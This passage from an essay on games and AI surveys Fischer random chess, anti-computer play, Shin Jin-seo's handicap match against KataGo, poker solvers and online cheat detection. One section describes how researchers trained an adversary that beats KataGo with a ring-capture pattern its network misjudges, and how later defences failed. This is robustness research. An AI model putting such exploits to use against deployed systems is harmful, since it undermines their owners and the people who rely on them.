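If engine files were a large part of what separates the best players, their ranking should change in Fischer random, where they can't rely on those files. McGourty lists both an ordinary and a Fischer random rating for 13 of the top entrants in a 2026 open tournament. The two differ by 28 points on average. Levon Aronian has the largest gap, with a Fischer random rating 57 points higher than his ordinary one. A gain of that size would raise his expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 58%. Carlsen leads both lists. The Fischer random ratings come from far fewer games, so they are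 only a rough guide, but they suggest that preparation helps some players noticeably without deciding who belongs to the elite. They are also evidence against the fear that results in shuffled chess are mostly luck.

Most players don't have the problem that the change is meant to solve. Opponents at a club rarely follow an engine for 15 moves, and somebody usually makes a decisive mistake later anyway. But most players would lose the openings they have learned, along with the books, courses and famous games that explain them. Barthelemy found the ordinary starting position unremarkable among the 960 and suggests that it may have survived because it is symmetrical, because it is easy to teach, or by cultural accident. Even so, having one position that everybody knows is useful.

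Spectators lose some of this shared knowledge too. Someone who follows ordinary chess can recognise a Ruy Lopez, guess what each side is trying to do and notice when a player departs from the usual moves. When the queen starts in the corner and both bishops start on one wing, many viewers can rely on little besides the engine's score, which shows who is ahead but not why. This objection is plausible, but testing it would require comparing how well the same viewers follow both kinds of game.

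Lack of money has been the most persistent problem. Mainz lost its championship when it lost its funding. *Freestyle Chess Calls Off India Event, Buettner Steps Down As CEO*, by TarjeiJS, reported that the 2025 tour had to cancel a planned stage in Delhi for lack of sponsors. In January 2026 Buettner still hoped to run a smaller tour that year. By February the plan was a single championship instead of a series, according to Perlen vom Bodensee's *2026 ohne Serie* (2026), which describes the 2025 tour as costly. World Chess wrote that a second championship had never been certain because large sponsors were hard to find. It will take place in 2027 at Buettner's Weissenhaus resort.

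## Playing the machine on altered terms: anti-computer play and handicaps

Shuffled pieces and shorter games are meant to improve contests between people. Some players have tried instead to give a person a real chance against the machine, either by steering it into positions it evaluates poorly or by accepting a head start.

### Blocked positions in chess

Anti-computer chess means playing for positions that an engine handles badly, even if they are not the best ones. For about two decades the usual choice was a closed position, in which the pawns are locked together and the pieces have few ways through. In an open position, a mistake tends to lose material within a few moves, and the engine's search finds the loss. In a closed one, a player may need 20 moves to reposition the knights and open a single file for an attack. An engine that searched 15 half-moves ahead did not reach the attack,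 and its hand-written evaluation rated most quiet moves about the same, so it moved its pieces back and forth while the human prepared. Kasparov beat X3D Fritz this way in a 2003 game.

Hikaru Nakamura took the method to an extreme in 2008, in an online blitz game against Rybka with three minutes for each side. Playing Black, he locked the pawns, shuffled his pieces and gave up rooks for less valuable pieces. Rybka's evaluation put it ahead, but it could not use its extra material without open lines. A chess game is drawn if each side makes 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. As that limit approached, Rybka moved a pawn to avoid the draw, which it scored below its calculated advantage, and this opened its own position. Nakamura broke through, promoted several pawns to bishops instead of queens as a joke, and won after 271 moves. Because players rarely publish failed attempts, the game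 shows that the weakness existed but not how often a grandmaster could exploit it.

Two improvements ended this kind of play. Engines began discarding unpromising moves earlier, which let them search much deeper in the same time. They also adopted neural networks, as Stockfish did in 2020. These networks learned from large numbers of games how blocked positions tend to turn out, so the score can drop long before the search reaches the loss of a piece. Stockfish's developers also made its score shrink towards zero as moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, which favours acting while the engine still has good ways to do so. Composers can still construct sealed positions that engines misjudge, but reaching one in a game is much harder against an opponent that keeps the position open.

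### The ring that Go programs misread

Superhuman Go programs have used neural networks from the start, and these networks turned out to have a weakness of their own. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a free Go engine that is among the strongest in the world. The adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo examined about 4,000 continuations per move, enough for superhuman play, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million. The adversary was otherwise a poor player and lost to human amateurs.

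In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small living group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring, which the adversary then surrounds from outside, often playing elsewhere in between. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until a move or two before its capture, when it is too late to save it. One hypothesis is that the network passes information about empty points from stone to stone and, in a ring, counts the same points more than once. Games between two copies of KataGo rarely produced such rings, so the network had few to learn from. A deeper search helps only if it reaches the capture, much as in the closed chess positions.

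Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, learned the pattern from the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a head start that would normally make the game hopeless. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who also worked on the study, suggested in Asia Business Daily's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* that such flaws may point to fundamental defects in deep learning. (The English headline has the result backwards.)

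KataGo's developers added cyclic positions to its training as a defence. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this and two other defences by training a new adversary against each.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made cyclic positions | 91% |
| Repeated rounds in which attacker and defender train against each other | 81% |
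| A different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

The defences stopped some of the old attacks, but most of the new ones were variations on the same ring. Each new adversary needed a lot of training, so the defences at least made the weakness harder to exploit.

KataGo has continued to improve since those tests. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz, in *go lives*, that volunteers still collect positions that KataGo misreads and use them for training. The familiar ring might fail today. Somebody would have to train new adversaries against the current networks to show that no variant works, and the 2024 results are a reason to expect that some would succeed.

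### Arimaa, a game designed against computers

After Deep Blue's victory, the computer engineer Omar Syed tried to create a whole game that would be difficult for programs. He and his young son Aamir designed Arimaa in 2002 to be playable with an ordinary chess set. Each side has an elephant, a camel, two horses, two dogs, two cats and eight rabbits. Stronger pieces can push or pull weaker ones, and a player wins by getting a rabbit to the far side of the board.

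A turn in Arimaa has up to four steps, which the player can divide among several pieces. This gives about 17,000 possible turns in a typical position, compared with about 35 moves in chess. Looking two turns ahead for each side means examining about 1.5 million sequences in chess and roughly 80 million billion in Arimaa. Each player also chooses from nearly 65 million starting arrangements, so nobody can build a useful library of openings.

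Syed offered $10,000 to the first program that could beat three strong human players in an official match on ordinary hardware by 2020. David Wu, who later created KataGo, met the challenge in 2015 with his program Sharp, which won seven of nine games. Sharp still searched ahead, but Wu had used records of expert games to train it to pick out the turns worth examining, so it could ignore nearly all the others. The enormous number of possible turns had protected human players only while programs lacked a good way to choose among them.

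### Two stones against KataGo

In Go, unequal players can have a close game if the weaker player takes Black and places two or more stones before White's first move. Before AlphaGo, people gave these handicap stones to computers. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, the programs Zen and Crazy Stone needed four or five to beat professionals of the top rank. Ten years after Lee's defeat, the world's best human player was receiving handicap stones from a computer.

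Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the top-ranked Go player, played KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul in July 2026. He received a two-stone handicap. White normally gets about 7.5 points for moving second, but KataGo got only half a point. Morse estimates Shin's total advantage at 18 to 18.5 points, while 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, puts it at about 17.

Professionals usually lost to Go programs even with a two-stone handicap. Morse says FineArt, a Chinese program, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals at that handicap, and slightly fewer against the very best. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee Sedol said he had lost with two stones and barely won a later game in which the AI had 20 seconds and he had unlimited time. In January 2019, after losing to the Korean program HanDol, Shin, then 18, told Aju News that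 his generation would find it difficult to win even if they worked hard.

The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and could not calculate during his turns. He received 250 million won, including his playing fees, and a car. The last column of the table assumes that he started 18.5 points ahead.

| Game | Moves | Result | Points of the lead lost |
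|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned | The whole lead |
| 19 July | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 | 14 |
| 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 | 7 |

In the first game, KataGo answered the two handicap stones with an odd-looking approach to a corner. According to Morse, Shin concluded that the engine was playing moves meant to exploit him rather than the best moves, and he became too cautious. When his position became worse than he wanted, he overcompensated by invading the centre and starting a fight, which he lost.

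For the second game, Shin chose one of the longest known corner sequences, which Chinese players call a "flying dagger". Professionals still make mistakes in it because it is so complicated, but Shin had memorised the correct moves, partly by studying KataGo's own analysis. Playing out the sequence also left KataGo less of the board in which to create complications. Shin later came under heavy pressure and said afterwards that he had thought for a while he was losing. He counted the endgame accurately and won after 4 hours and 50 minutes. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, described him as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

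The third game had little fighting. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shin attacked at move 80, turned a large area from the top edge to the centre into territory, and then kept recounting the score until the end. His plan to avoid fights was also partly psychological. When KataGo leaves a weak group undefended, a human opponent assumes it has already calculated a reply and may not dare to attack, even if the attack would work.

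### Why a 99% forecast did not favour the human

KataGo's forecast put Shin's chance of winning the third game at 99% before a normal move had been played. KataGo learns such forecasts from games against itself, so the figure estimates how often Black would win if KataGo took over both sides. That estimate was probably sound, but it didn't measure Shin's own chances. Professionals who start with the same lead against FineArt win only about one game in ten.

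In a 240-move game Shin makes about 120 moves, so he loses an 18.5-point lead if his moves are worth, on average, 0.15 points less than KataGo's. Many moves are obvious and lose nothing, but one bad judgement in a large exchange can lose ten points. In the second game he lost about 0.10 points per move, and in the third about 0.06. Morse thinks that Shin calculated variations better than KataGo throughout the match, and that KataGo's advantage lay in judging the positions at the end of them. A player who reads a variation correctly still has to judge whether it leaves him ahead by nine points or by seven.

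If Shin's chance of winning each game had been 10%, as in the online games, he would have won at least two of three only 2.8% of the time. At 15%, it would have been 6%. Luck could explain the result, but Shin is the strongest player in the world and had hours to think instead of a minute a move. The engine's settings probably helped him too. KataGo has a mode for handicap games, which its developers trained by playing a copy that searched more against one that searched less. The stronger copy learned aggressive moves that a weaker opponent would struggle to answer. The organisers had turned this mode down for the match, which may be why KataGo rarely gambled when it was behind.

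### What the margins say about the gap

Shin lost only 7 points of his lead in the third game, about what Black's first move is worth in an even game without compensation. Morse notes that this would imply a close game with no extra stones, but he doesn't believe it. *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, an unsigned commentary from Live in the Future, makes a similar calculation and concludes that the gap depends on Shin's style of play, though it concedes that three games are too few to test this.

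The subtraction is unreliable because a head start changes how both sides should play. Shin could give up a few points whenever that removed a danger. Without the stones, he would have had to get ahead through the kind of risky fighting that lost him the first game. According to the same commentary, Shin considers an even game impossible to win at present. Three games are also too few to estimate his winning chance at two stones precisely. With two wins, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 99% per game.

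The result establishes that a top professional can hold a two-stone lead against this version of KataGo under these conditions. Many had doubted this, and 观察者网, citing the news agency Yonhap, reports that people in the Go world would have counted a single win as a success.

Some headlines claimed much more and left out the two-stone handicap. 서울신문's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) called Shin the first human to break through the KataGo barrier and mentioned the two stones only in the article text. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* also omitted them from its headline and called him the first human to defeat KataGo. Pelrine had beaten a KataGo-based program without a handicap three years earlier. The Chinese headline in 观察者网 began with the two stones.

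### Removing a piece in chess

Chess players can create a handicap by removing one of the engine's pieces or pawns, but the steps are coarser than in Go. In 2007 Rybka started every game a pawn down against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest and still won the match 5½–2½. A knight was too large a handicap for the engines of 2020. In April of that year, the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 with an extra knight.

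An ordinary chess engine plays badly when it gives odds. Because it assumes perfect replies, it evaluates every continuation as losing when it starts a knight down, and picks one that loses slowly. That may mean exchanging pieces, which makes the opponent's task easier. Volunteers on the Leela project therefore trained networks on games that begin with a piece missing, and adjusted the search to assume a weaker opponent. These versions keep pieces on the board and create positions where a person is likely to make a mistake. KataGo's handicap mode applies the same idea.

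Since 2024, people have been able to play these networks on Lichess with Leela missing a knight, a rook or even its queen. Grandmasters have lost many blitz games with an extra knight, which would have been hard to imagine when Smerdon won. Casual online games are a rough measure, because players may experiment or stop whenever they like. A grandmaster with more time can also exchange pieces and use the extra knight more safely, so fast and slow games may need different odds.

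### Fixing a flaw or resetting the odds

An exploit can help developers by revealing a fault that did not appear in ordinary games, but it is a poor basis for a regular contest. Once players know the pattern, each game repeats it, and an update to the program can end the contest. Even if the weakness survives several updates, the human still depends on the developers not fixing it.

Organisers can adjust a handicap instead. In the traditional ten-game matches between Go professionals, a player who got four wins ahead had to give the opponent better terms from then on. Compensation points allow much smaller changes than stones. Morse sometimes takes 35 points from KataGo and no extra stones so that he can practise from a normal opening.

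Morse has heard that the sponsors of Shin's match want to hold one every year against the top-ranked player. In the next match, the human may again get a two-stone head start, but KataGo may use its full handicap mode and calculate during the human's turn. If Shin wins again, they might try a one-stone head start with those features off. Shin would welcome a harder test, according to 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026).

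These changes could keep the match close, but its results would be poor evidence of whether people are catching up. To measure that, the organisers would have to keep the same version of KataGo, settings and time limits, and vary only the points.

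## Keeping poker playable when perfect advice is cheap

Cheating with a program does more direct harm in poker than in chess, because a poker cheat takes opponents' money, while an online chess cheat usually takes only their rating points. Poker victims also have little evidence to examine, since a player who folds doesn't show the cards, whereas anyone can check a chess game with an engine afterwards. Noam Brown, one of the creators of Libratus, says in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) that a player sees perhaps a third of an opponent's hands.

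Online poker also has no equivalent of FIDE. Private companies write the rules, keep the records and judge cheating accusations, and they usually take a fee from each pot. Bots, programs that play without a human, pay this fee too, so a site loses income when it removes them. It may lose more, however, if honest players leave. Some regulators set minimum duties. The Gambling Commission's *RTS 16*, a British technical standard, requires sites to warn customers that they may be playing against bots or people with software help. Sites must also state which software they permit, and "implement measures intended to deter, prevent, and detect" whatever they prohibit. The standard lets companies decide what to prohibit.

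### How a solver finds a balanced strategy

A solver needs a description of one situation: the shared cards, the pot, the players' remaining chips, the bet sizes to consider, and each player's range, meaning all the hands that player might hold. It then plays the situation against itself repeatedly, shifting its strategy toward actions that would have won more than its current mix of actions. How much more an action would have won is called its regret.

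At first the solver chooses among the available actions at random. After each round it calculates what each action would have won on average with every possible hand against the opponent's current strategy. It subtracts what its current mix of actions won with that hand and adds the difference to a running total for each action. In the next round it plays each action in proportion to its total and ignores actions with negative totals. If a hand has totals of +30 for calling, +10 for raising and −20 for folding, the solver calls 75% of the time, raises 25% and never folds.

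Because both sides adjust at once, their strategies swing back and forth. In a two-player game without fees, however, their average strategies over all rounds approach an equilibrium, in which neither player could win more by changing strategy alone. The solver outputs these averages. This convergence is not guaranteed with three or more players, though Pluribus showed that related methods can work well there in practice.

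A bet on the last card shows what balance means. Suppose the pot is $100 and a player bets another $100. The opponent has a bluff-catcher, a hand that beats every bluff and loses to every strong hand the bettor might hold. Calling costs $100 and can win $200, so if w is the chance of winning, the call breaks even when

200w = 100(1 − w), or w = 1/3.

A balanced bettor therefore bluffs with a third of the hands in the betting range, for example 10 bluffs alongside 20 strong hands. With 15 bluffs, the opponent could always call and gain about $29 on average. With only five, calling would lose $40 on average, so the opponent could fold every bluff-catcher and the strong hands would win nothing beyond the pot. The opponent also has to balance calls and folds. A bluff risks $100 to win $100, so calling half the time makes it break even.

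For a bet of b times the pot, the balanced share of bluffs is b/(1 + 2b) and the balanced calling rate is 1/(1 + b).

| Bet | Share of bluffs | Calling rate | Bluffs alongside 20 strong hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 25% | 67% | 7 |
| The pot | 33% | 50% | 10 |
| Twice the pot | 40% | 33% | 13 |
| Ten times the pot | 48% | 9% | 18 |

At these rates the opponent gains nothing by calling, so each hand the bettor plays this way is worth the whole pot on average. The bettor can play 30 hands this way with pot-sized bets, and about 38 with bets of ten times the pot. Very large bets can therefore be profitable, as long as the opponent rarely holds a hand that beats the bettor's strong hands.

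### What professionals learned from solvers

Before 2017, most professionals bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, and associated much larger bets with bad players. Brown recalls in the same interview that Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. Opponents with the second-best possible hand sat for minutes trying to decide whether it was bluffing. The professionals still lost, even though the researchers gave them a log of all the program's hands at the end of each day. They went home intending to make more of these overbets, which have since become much more common at high stakes. Brown says that all professionals now train with bots.

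Players who studied solvers early probably gained the most, because their opponents had not yet learned how to respond. Once everyone at a table has studied the same solutions, the advantage disappears. Poker players win only what others lose, minus the site's fee, so if all of them improve equally, none earns more. They still have to spend time and money on study software because anyone who stops studying falls behind, so the companies that sell it benefit whether or not the players do.

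The advice is also less perfect than its reputation suggests. PokerSkill's *RTA (real-time assistance)*, a training site's glossary entry, points out that a solver has to assume both players' ranges and bet sizes and can't detect how far the real opponent departs from them. Balanced play doesn't earn the most against a weak opponent. If someone folds to 70% of pot-sized bets, each $100 bluff into a $100 pot earns $40 on average, so the best response is to bluff with every weak hand, while a solver's balanced strategy would bluff with only a few. Even so, the solver's advice would save most players from many expensive mistakes.

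### Where the sites draw the line

Most sites let players study with solvers away from the table but ban real-time assistance, which is software help during a hand or game. Valentin Kuzub's ICMIZER, for example, calculates when to go all-in or fold in a tournament. His help page *Can I Use ICMIZER and PokerStars at the Same Time?* tells customers that PokerStars allows the program only after they have closed the poker software. PokerStars' *Third Party Tools and Services Policy Reference Guide* (2015) explains the rule by saying that the company's detection methods could not determine whether someone with the poker software open was playing.

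Charts worked out in advance are harder to classify. A beginner's table of good starting hands is only a memory aid, but a large enough collection of charts can do the job of a solver. PokerStars wanted to keep the beginner's chart without letting experienced players follow detailed instructions "blindly". Its 2015 guide allowed charts that fitted on a sheet of A4 in one or two tables, or that used only two or three basic factors, such as the starting hand, the player's seat and the number of chips. It banned charts that needed electronic navigation, and any so comprehensive that unrelated players would play alike. The company acknowledged that a stricter rule would be unenforceable because players could keep the charts on paper. GGPoker, a rival site, bans all charts during play, according to *Fedor Holz Says WSOP Bans Are Coming for Online Poker Cheaters*. This rule is clearer but almost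 impossible to enforce for the same reason.

Tracking software stores a player's past hands and can show statistics about each opponent in a heads-up display over the table, such as how often that person folds to a raise. These statistics show whom to exploit and how, although they aren't advice. In 2015, PokerStars allowed displays if they showed only numbers and drew on hands the user had played. It banned shared databases, automatic labels for types of player, and statistics that changed with the situation. RedStar Poker's *Prohibited software during poker games* bans automatic colour markers that identify weak players, as well as any tool that "offers advice on what action to take by reading the current game state".

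Since October 2026 GGPoker has had a much stricter policy on these tools.

| Aid used while the poker software is open | PokerStars, 2015 | GGPoker, from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bot or solver | Banned | Banned |
| Simple starting-hand chart | Allowed | Banned |
| Tracker with numerical display | Allowed, own hands only | Banned |
| Shortcut keys that ignore the cards | Allowed | Banned if they need outside software |
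| Operating-system tool for arranging windows | Allowed | Allowed |

Seating scripts help their users before a hand begins by searching the lobby for losing players and grabbing a seat at their table faster than a human could. In October 2025, the site CoinPoker announced action against several accounts that used them. Card Player, a poker magazine, noted that most players don't consider the practice outright cheating, but it takes money from the newcomers a site most needs to keep.

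Anonymous tables make trackers and seating scripts much less useful. If opponents appear only as seat numbers, a player can't build a file on them or look for a known loser. But players also can't follow a suspicious opponent from one session to the next, so they depend even more on the site to catch cheats. Identity checks, such as requiring a passport and proof of address, make it harder for a banned player to return under a new name or for one person to run hundreds of accounts. They don't show who is at the computer, or whether that person has a solver open on another one.

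### How sites look for cheats

Sites can scan a player's computer for forbidden programs. ACR Poker has banned virtual machines, which can hide one program from another, and remote-access tools. It warns players for a first offence and can permanently ban them and confiscate their funds for later ones. But scanning the computer used to play can't detect a solver on a second computer or a phone.

Sites therefore also have to look at how people play. Luck affects results so much that detecting assistance from results alone takes a long time. In no-limit hold'em, a player's winnings over 100 hands typically have a standard deviation of around 100 big blinds. If real-time assistance adds five big blinds per 100 hands, a player needs 160,000 hands for the total gain to reach twice the standard deviation of their total winnings. At 300 hands an hour across several tables, this takes more than 500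 hours.

A poker site can learn more about whether a player is cheating from their decisions than from their results. It can compare the player's betting and calling rates with a solver's across thousands of situations, and check whether they take longer over difficult decisions than easy ones. A solver often recommends a mix, such as betting 30% of the time with a certain hand, so a single decision proves little, but few people could reproduce hundreds of such percentages from memory. As with the z-scores in chess, the strength of the evidence depends on how many players the site tests and how many of them cheat. Honest players who have memorised the same solutions also make the comparison harder.

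Companies that sell solver advice may have better evidence of cheating. In March 2025 GGPoker closed 31 accounts in partnership with GTO Wizard, which sells access to a library of solved situations. Such a company can record when a customer looks up a situation, and a poker site can record when a player faces it. If boards that differ only by a swap of suits count as the same, a randomly chosen lookup has at most about a 1 in 900 chance of showing the same first three shared cards as a given hand, so several matches within seconds of the hands would be very hard to explain innocently. The company would have no such record of a cheat who used a private solver.

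Fedor Holz, a professional who serves as GGPoker's integrity ambassador, said after the closures that using real-time assistance on the site would lead to a ban from the World Series of Poker, the best-known series of live tournaments. The threat is credible because GGPoker's owner also controls the World Series brand, and losing access to the World Series is a much greater deterrent than losing one online account. But a wrong decision by one company's security team could then cost a professional both online and live income.

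### Malware and the ban on trackers

In September 2026 a security researcher revealed that attackers had been watching some online poker players' screens and could see their cards. Players call someone with this access a superuser. The attackers got in through two compromised programs that players ran alongside their poker software. One was Jurojin, which arranges tables and provides shortcut keys. About 30 high-stakes players are known to have been targets (Sofen, 2026, *Third-Party Software Company Impacted By Online Poker Cyber Attack Issues Statement*). Jurojin said that from June 2025 to January 2026 an attacker had sometimes replaced the update sent to one group of users with a tampered version. The Spanish professional Ignacio Moron told reporters that he lost $60,000 in 15 minutes to an account called "Paul Gregg". *Superuser Scandal* (Richards, 2026) reports that two sites had received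 warnings about that account, and that one of them banned it, confiscated $100,000 and refunded victims.

GGPoker responded on 15 October by banning all outside poker software from running alongside its own. The named programs include Jurojin, three popular trackers and the general-purpose scripting tool AutoHotkey (Walsh, 2026, *GGPoker Bans All Third-Party Poker Software After Security Incident*). GGPoker argued that it can't see or control how such programs handle information. Automatic warnings were set to begin on 1 December, and USPoker's *GGPoker sets Dec. 1 for ban on PokerTracker 4, Hand2Note* (2026) adds that players who ignore them risk suspension or a ban. An optional feature, Screen Guard, hides the table from screenshots and remote-viewing programs, but it can't prevent someone from photographing the screen with a phone.

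The company also introduced a test for superusers, players who can see their opponents' cards. After each hand, the system checks whether every decision was right given the cards the opponent actually held. Suppose a player faces 100 pot-sized bets from balanced opponents, each time with a bluff-catcher, a hand that beats only bluffs. About a third of the bets are bluffs, but an honest player can't tell which. Folding every time is right in about 67 cases, with a standard deviation of 4.7, and no other honest approach would be right as often on average. A superuser who is right all 100 times is seven standard deviations above that average. But one who uses the stolen information in only ten hands and folds the rest gains about three correct decisions, which looks like ordinary luck. The test also can't detect players who use solvers, because a solver doesn't know the opponent's cards.

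Banning trackers takes away a tool that outsiders have used to catch cheats. The coach Patrick Howard flagged the player at the centre of the malware case after reviewing 32,780 hands. In an earlier superuser case at GGPoker, a poster on the Two Plus Two forum pointed out the abnormal win rate of an account named "Moneytaker69", and Card Player reported that GGPoker then confirmed the breach. Miller (2026) reports in *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban arrives* that, under the new policy, developers must remove all compatibility with GGPoker to get off its warning list. If they comply, players will find it harder to analyse their hands with these tools even after a session. The security argument is reasonable, but GGPoker could offset some of the loss by publishing anonymised hands after a delay.

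### What the published counts mean

A company that closes 31 accounts may have very few cheats or may have missed most of them. The figure doesn't show how common cheating is unless the company also reports how many accounts it checked. The company also has reasons to publish enough closures to look vigilant but not so many that they frighten customers.

The site QQPK, which mainly serves Asian markets under a licence from Anjouan in the Comoros, offers a rare chance to compare a company's figures on cheating with an outsider's. In October 2026 it announced that it had permanently banned 724 accounts for automated play and other serious violations. Three days later, an anonymous analyst who had collected 24 million player-hands from 3.78 million dealt hands over three months put the number of bots at around 12,000. *QQPK Poker Bot Claims* (Mullan, 2026) reports the analyst's estimate that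 bots had played 17.5 million of those player-hands, or 73%. A separate group on Two Plus Two had flagged only 2,587 suspicious accounts, although it reviewed slightly more dealt hands, about 4.18 million.

The analyst published 11,469 account names for others to check, and ran the same filters on a database of PokerStars tournaments of similar size without finding a match. That result makes a large number of false alarms less likely but doesn't rule them out, because QQPK's honest players may differ from those on PokerStars. The suspected bots averaged only about 1,500 hands each, too few to judge most accounts on playing style alone. The case against them depends more on what they have in common, such as the identical templates that hundreds of the names follow. People who learned from the same charts could also play alike, but they would be unlikely to choose matching names. QQPK has not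 denied that bots were present, and it promised $300,000 in remediation. Even if the analyst were wrong about half of the accounts, the company's bans would have covered only about one bot in eight.

### The laptop at the 2024 final table

Live poker is easier to supervise than online poker because everyone is in one room, but players and spectators have phones and laptops there too. An early dispute was over a printed chart showing when to go all-in. The tournament director, Jack Effel, ruled that players may not use any tool during a hand. A legal columnist in Card Player doubted that Nevada's law against gambling devices covered such charts, so the organiser had to ban them on its own authority.

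In July 2024 Jonathan Tamayo won the World Series of Poker Main Event and its $10 million prize. During the final table, his friends in the audience had a laptop with poker strategy software, and he spoke to them between hands. Critics called this real-time assistance, but he broke no rule in force at the time. PokerSkill's definition covers only advice on a hand still in progress. It excludes talking between hands, although a player could still learn that way how to handle a situation likely to come up again within minutes.

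The organisers closed this gap at their next major series, held in the Bahamas that December. *New Rules for WSOP Paradise* reports that they banned players and spectators from using charts, apps or any other electronic assistance inside the tournament room. The organisers also banned electronic devices at the table once only three tables remained. Players risk penalties up to disqualification, and officials would have removed Tamayo's supporters from the area under these rules. A player can still hear a coach's solver analysis outside the room during a break, so the ban delays the advice but doesn't prevent it.

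### Whether machines drove players to live poker

Some players believe that fear of bots and solvers has pushed people from online poker to live tournaments. The Main Event is a convenient test because each player can enter only once, so the number of entries equals the number of players. That number has changed a great deal, but mostly for other reasons.

| Year | Entries | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
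| 2003 | 839 | An amateur who had qualified online won |
| 2006 | 8,773 | Congress restricted payments to gambling sites that autumn |
| 2007 | 6,358 | Many sites stopped buying seats directly for their qualifiers |
| 2010 | 7,319 | |
| 2011 | 6,865 | Prosecutors shut the largest sites to Americans in April |
| 2015 | 6,420 | Powerful solvers for home computers came on sale |
| 2019 | 8,569 | |
| 2021 | 6,650 | The pandemic still restricted travel |
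| 2022 | 8,663 | |
| 2023 | 10,043 | |
| 2024 | 10,112 | |
| 2025 | 9,735 | |

Entries to the World Series of Poker Main Event in Las Vegas fell by 6% in 2011, when the largest online poker sites closed to Americans, and were 12% below the 2010 level by 2015. Online sites had been running cheap qualifying tournaments for the event, so without them fewer people could afford to play. Live and online poker therefore seem to support each other at least as much as they compete, although people who play for small stakes at a local casino may behave differently.

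The 33% rise in entries from 2015 to 2019 fits the theory about machines, since it followed the spread of solvers, but it also fits an improving American economy. The end of travel restrictions is the obvious explanation for the jump in 2022 and probably explains part of the next year's. Entries then levelled off and fell by 4% in 2025, while solvers kept getting cheaper and faster. Some high-stakes professionals may well have left online games because of cheating, but they are too few to noticeably change the size of a field of ten thousand. A better test would follow individual online players before and after a scandal on their site, and see whether those who quit entered more live events than those who stayed.

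## Training with machines and what it does to human skill

Chess and Go players study with engines, and poker players with solvers, to prepare for games where they can't use them. Chess and Go offer the best evidence on whether this makes people better players, because databases hold the moves of professional games from long before engines existed, and a modern engine can score each move.

### How players study with an engine

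Go professionals used to find new strategies by reviewing top players' tournament games and discussing them with each other, according to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020). *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) quotes interviews in which Shin Jin-seo recalls that players used to replay a finished game together and discuss which move had been the mistake. Shin began studying with an engine in 2017, and in 2026 he beat KataGo with two extra stones.

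In the modern routine, the player takes a position from a recent game or a planned opening, picks a move, and estimates who is ahead before switching on the engine. A Go engine lists three to five moves with the probability of winning after each, and shows how the next five to ten moves might go. If the engine ranks a different move higher, the player still has to work out why, because its output includes no explanation. One way is to enter the rejected move, look at the engine's reply, try the most natural defence, and continue until the damage is visible on the board, such as a group of stones that can't escape.

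Shin uses the probabilities to decide which moves need attention. He calls a move an error if it lowers his chance of winning from 60% to 40%, and a critical mistake if the drop is from 80% to 20%. He also uses the engine to predict what opponents will play early in the game.

Guessing the move is the easiest step to skip, but players who skip it can't tell whether they would have found the move themselves. Some programs for amateurs are meant to prevent this. *Fritz 21 is here!* (2026), ChessBase's advertisement for its software, promises practice games at the user's level and hints during training.

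### Chess computers as sparring partners

The first commercial chess computers were too weak to correct a grandmaster, but their owners could play against them at any time. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) examines how much this helped players who lacked good human opponents. Western Europeans could buy chess computers from 1977, while Soviet players had almost no access until 1989. The study covers about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000. It compares the change in Western players' results with the change in Soviet players' results over the same years, to cancel out anything that affected both groups equally.

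Access to chess computers raised players' ratings by an average of about 11 Elo points. This is a small effect: under the Elo formula, it raises a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. The average includes players in the region who never used a chess computer, so regular users may have gained more. Western players and the comparison group had developed similarly before 1977, and the Western advantage disappeared after 1989.

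Soviet chess changed in many other ways after 1989, so the end of the gap is weak evidence on its own. Comparisons within each region are more convincing. The gains were concentrated among players weaker than the best machine on sale that year, which is hard to explain by politics. They were also about a quarter smaller where chess events were one standard deviation more common, as expected if the machines were replacing scarce human partners. Early machines always opened the same way with White, so their owners usually took White themselves. Western players' moves did improve more with White than with Black, but the difference was not statistically significant.

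Chess computers did not fully replace human training partners. Gaessler and Piezunka found that in games between Western and Soviet players, those with access to chess computers benefited less from an opponent's blunders than those without access. They counted a move as a blunder if it was among the worst tenth by lost value. The likely reason for the difference is that computers rarely make careless human mistakes, so players who train with them get little practice in exploiting such mistakes. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that a program would be a better trainer if it occasionally blundered like a human.

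### Better moves in Go after AlphaGo

Go professionals suddenly had a much stronger teacher. AlphaGo was never on sale, but in February 2017 the free program Leela began using similar methods and became the first publicly available engine to surpass the best humans.

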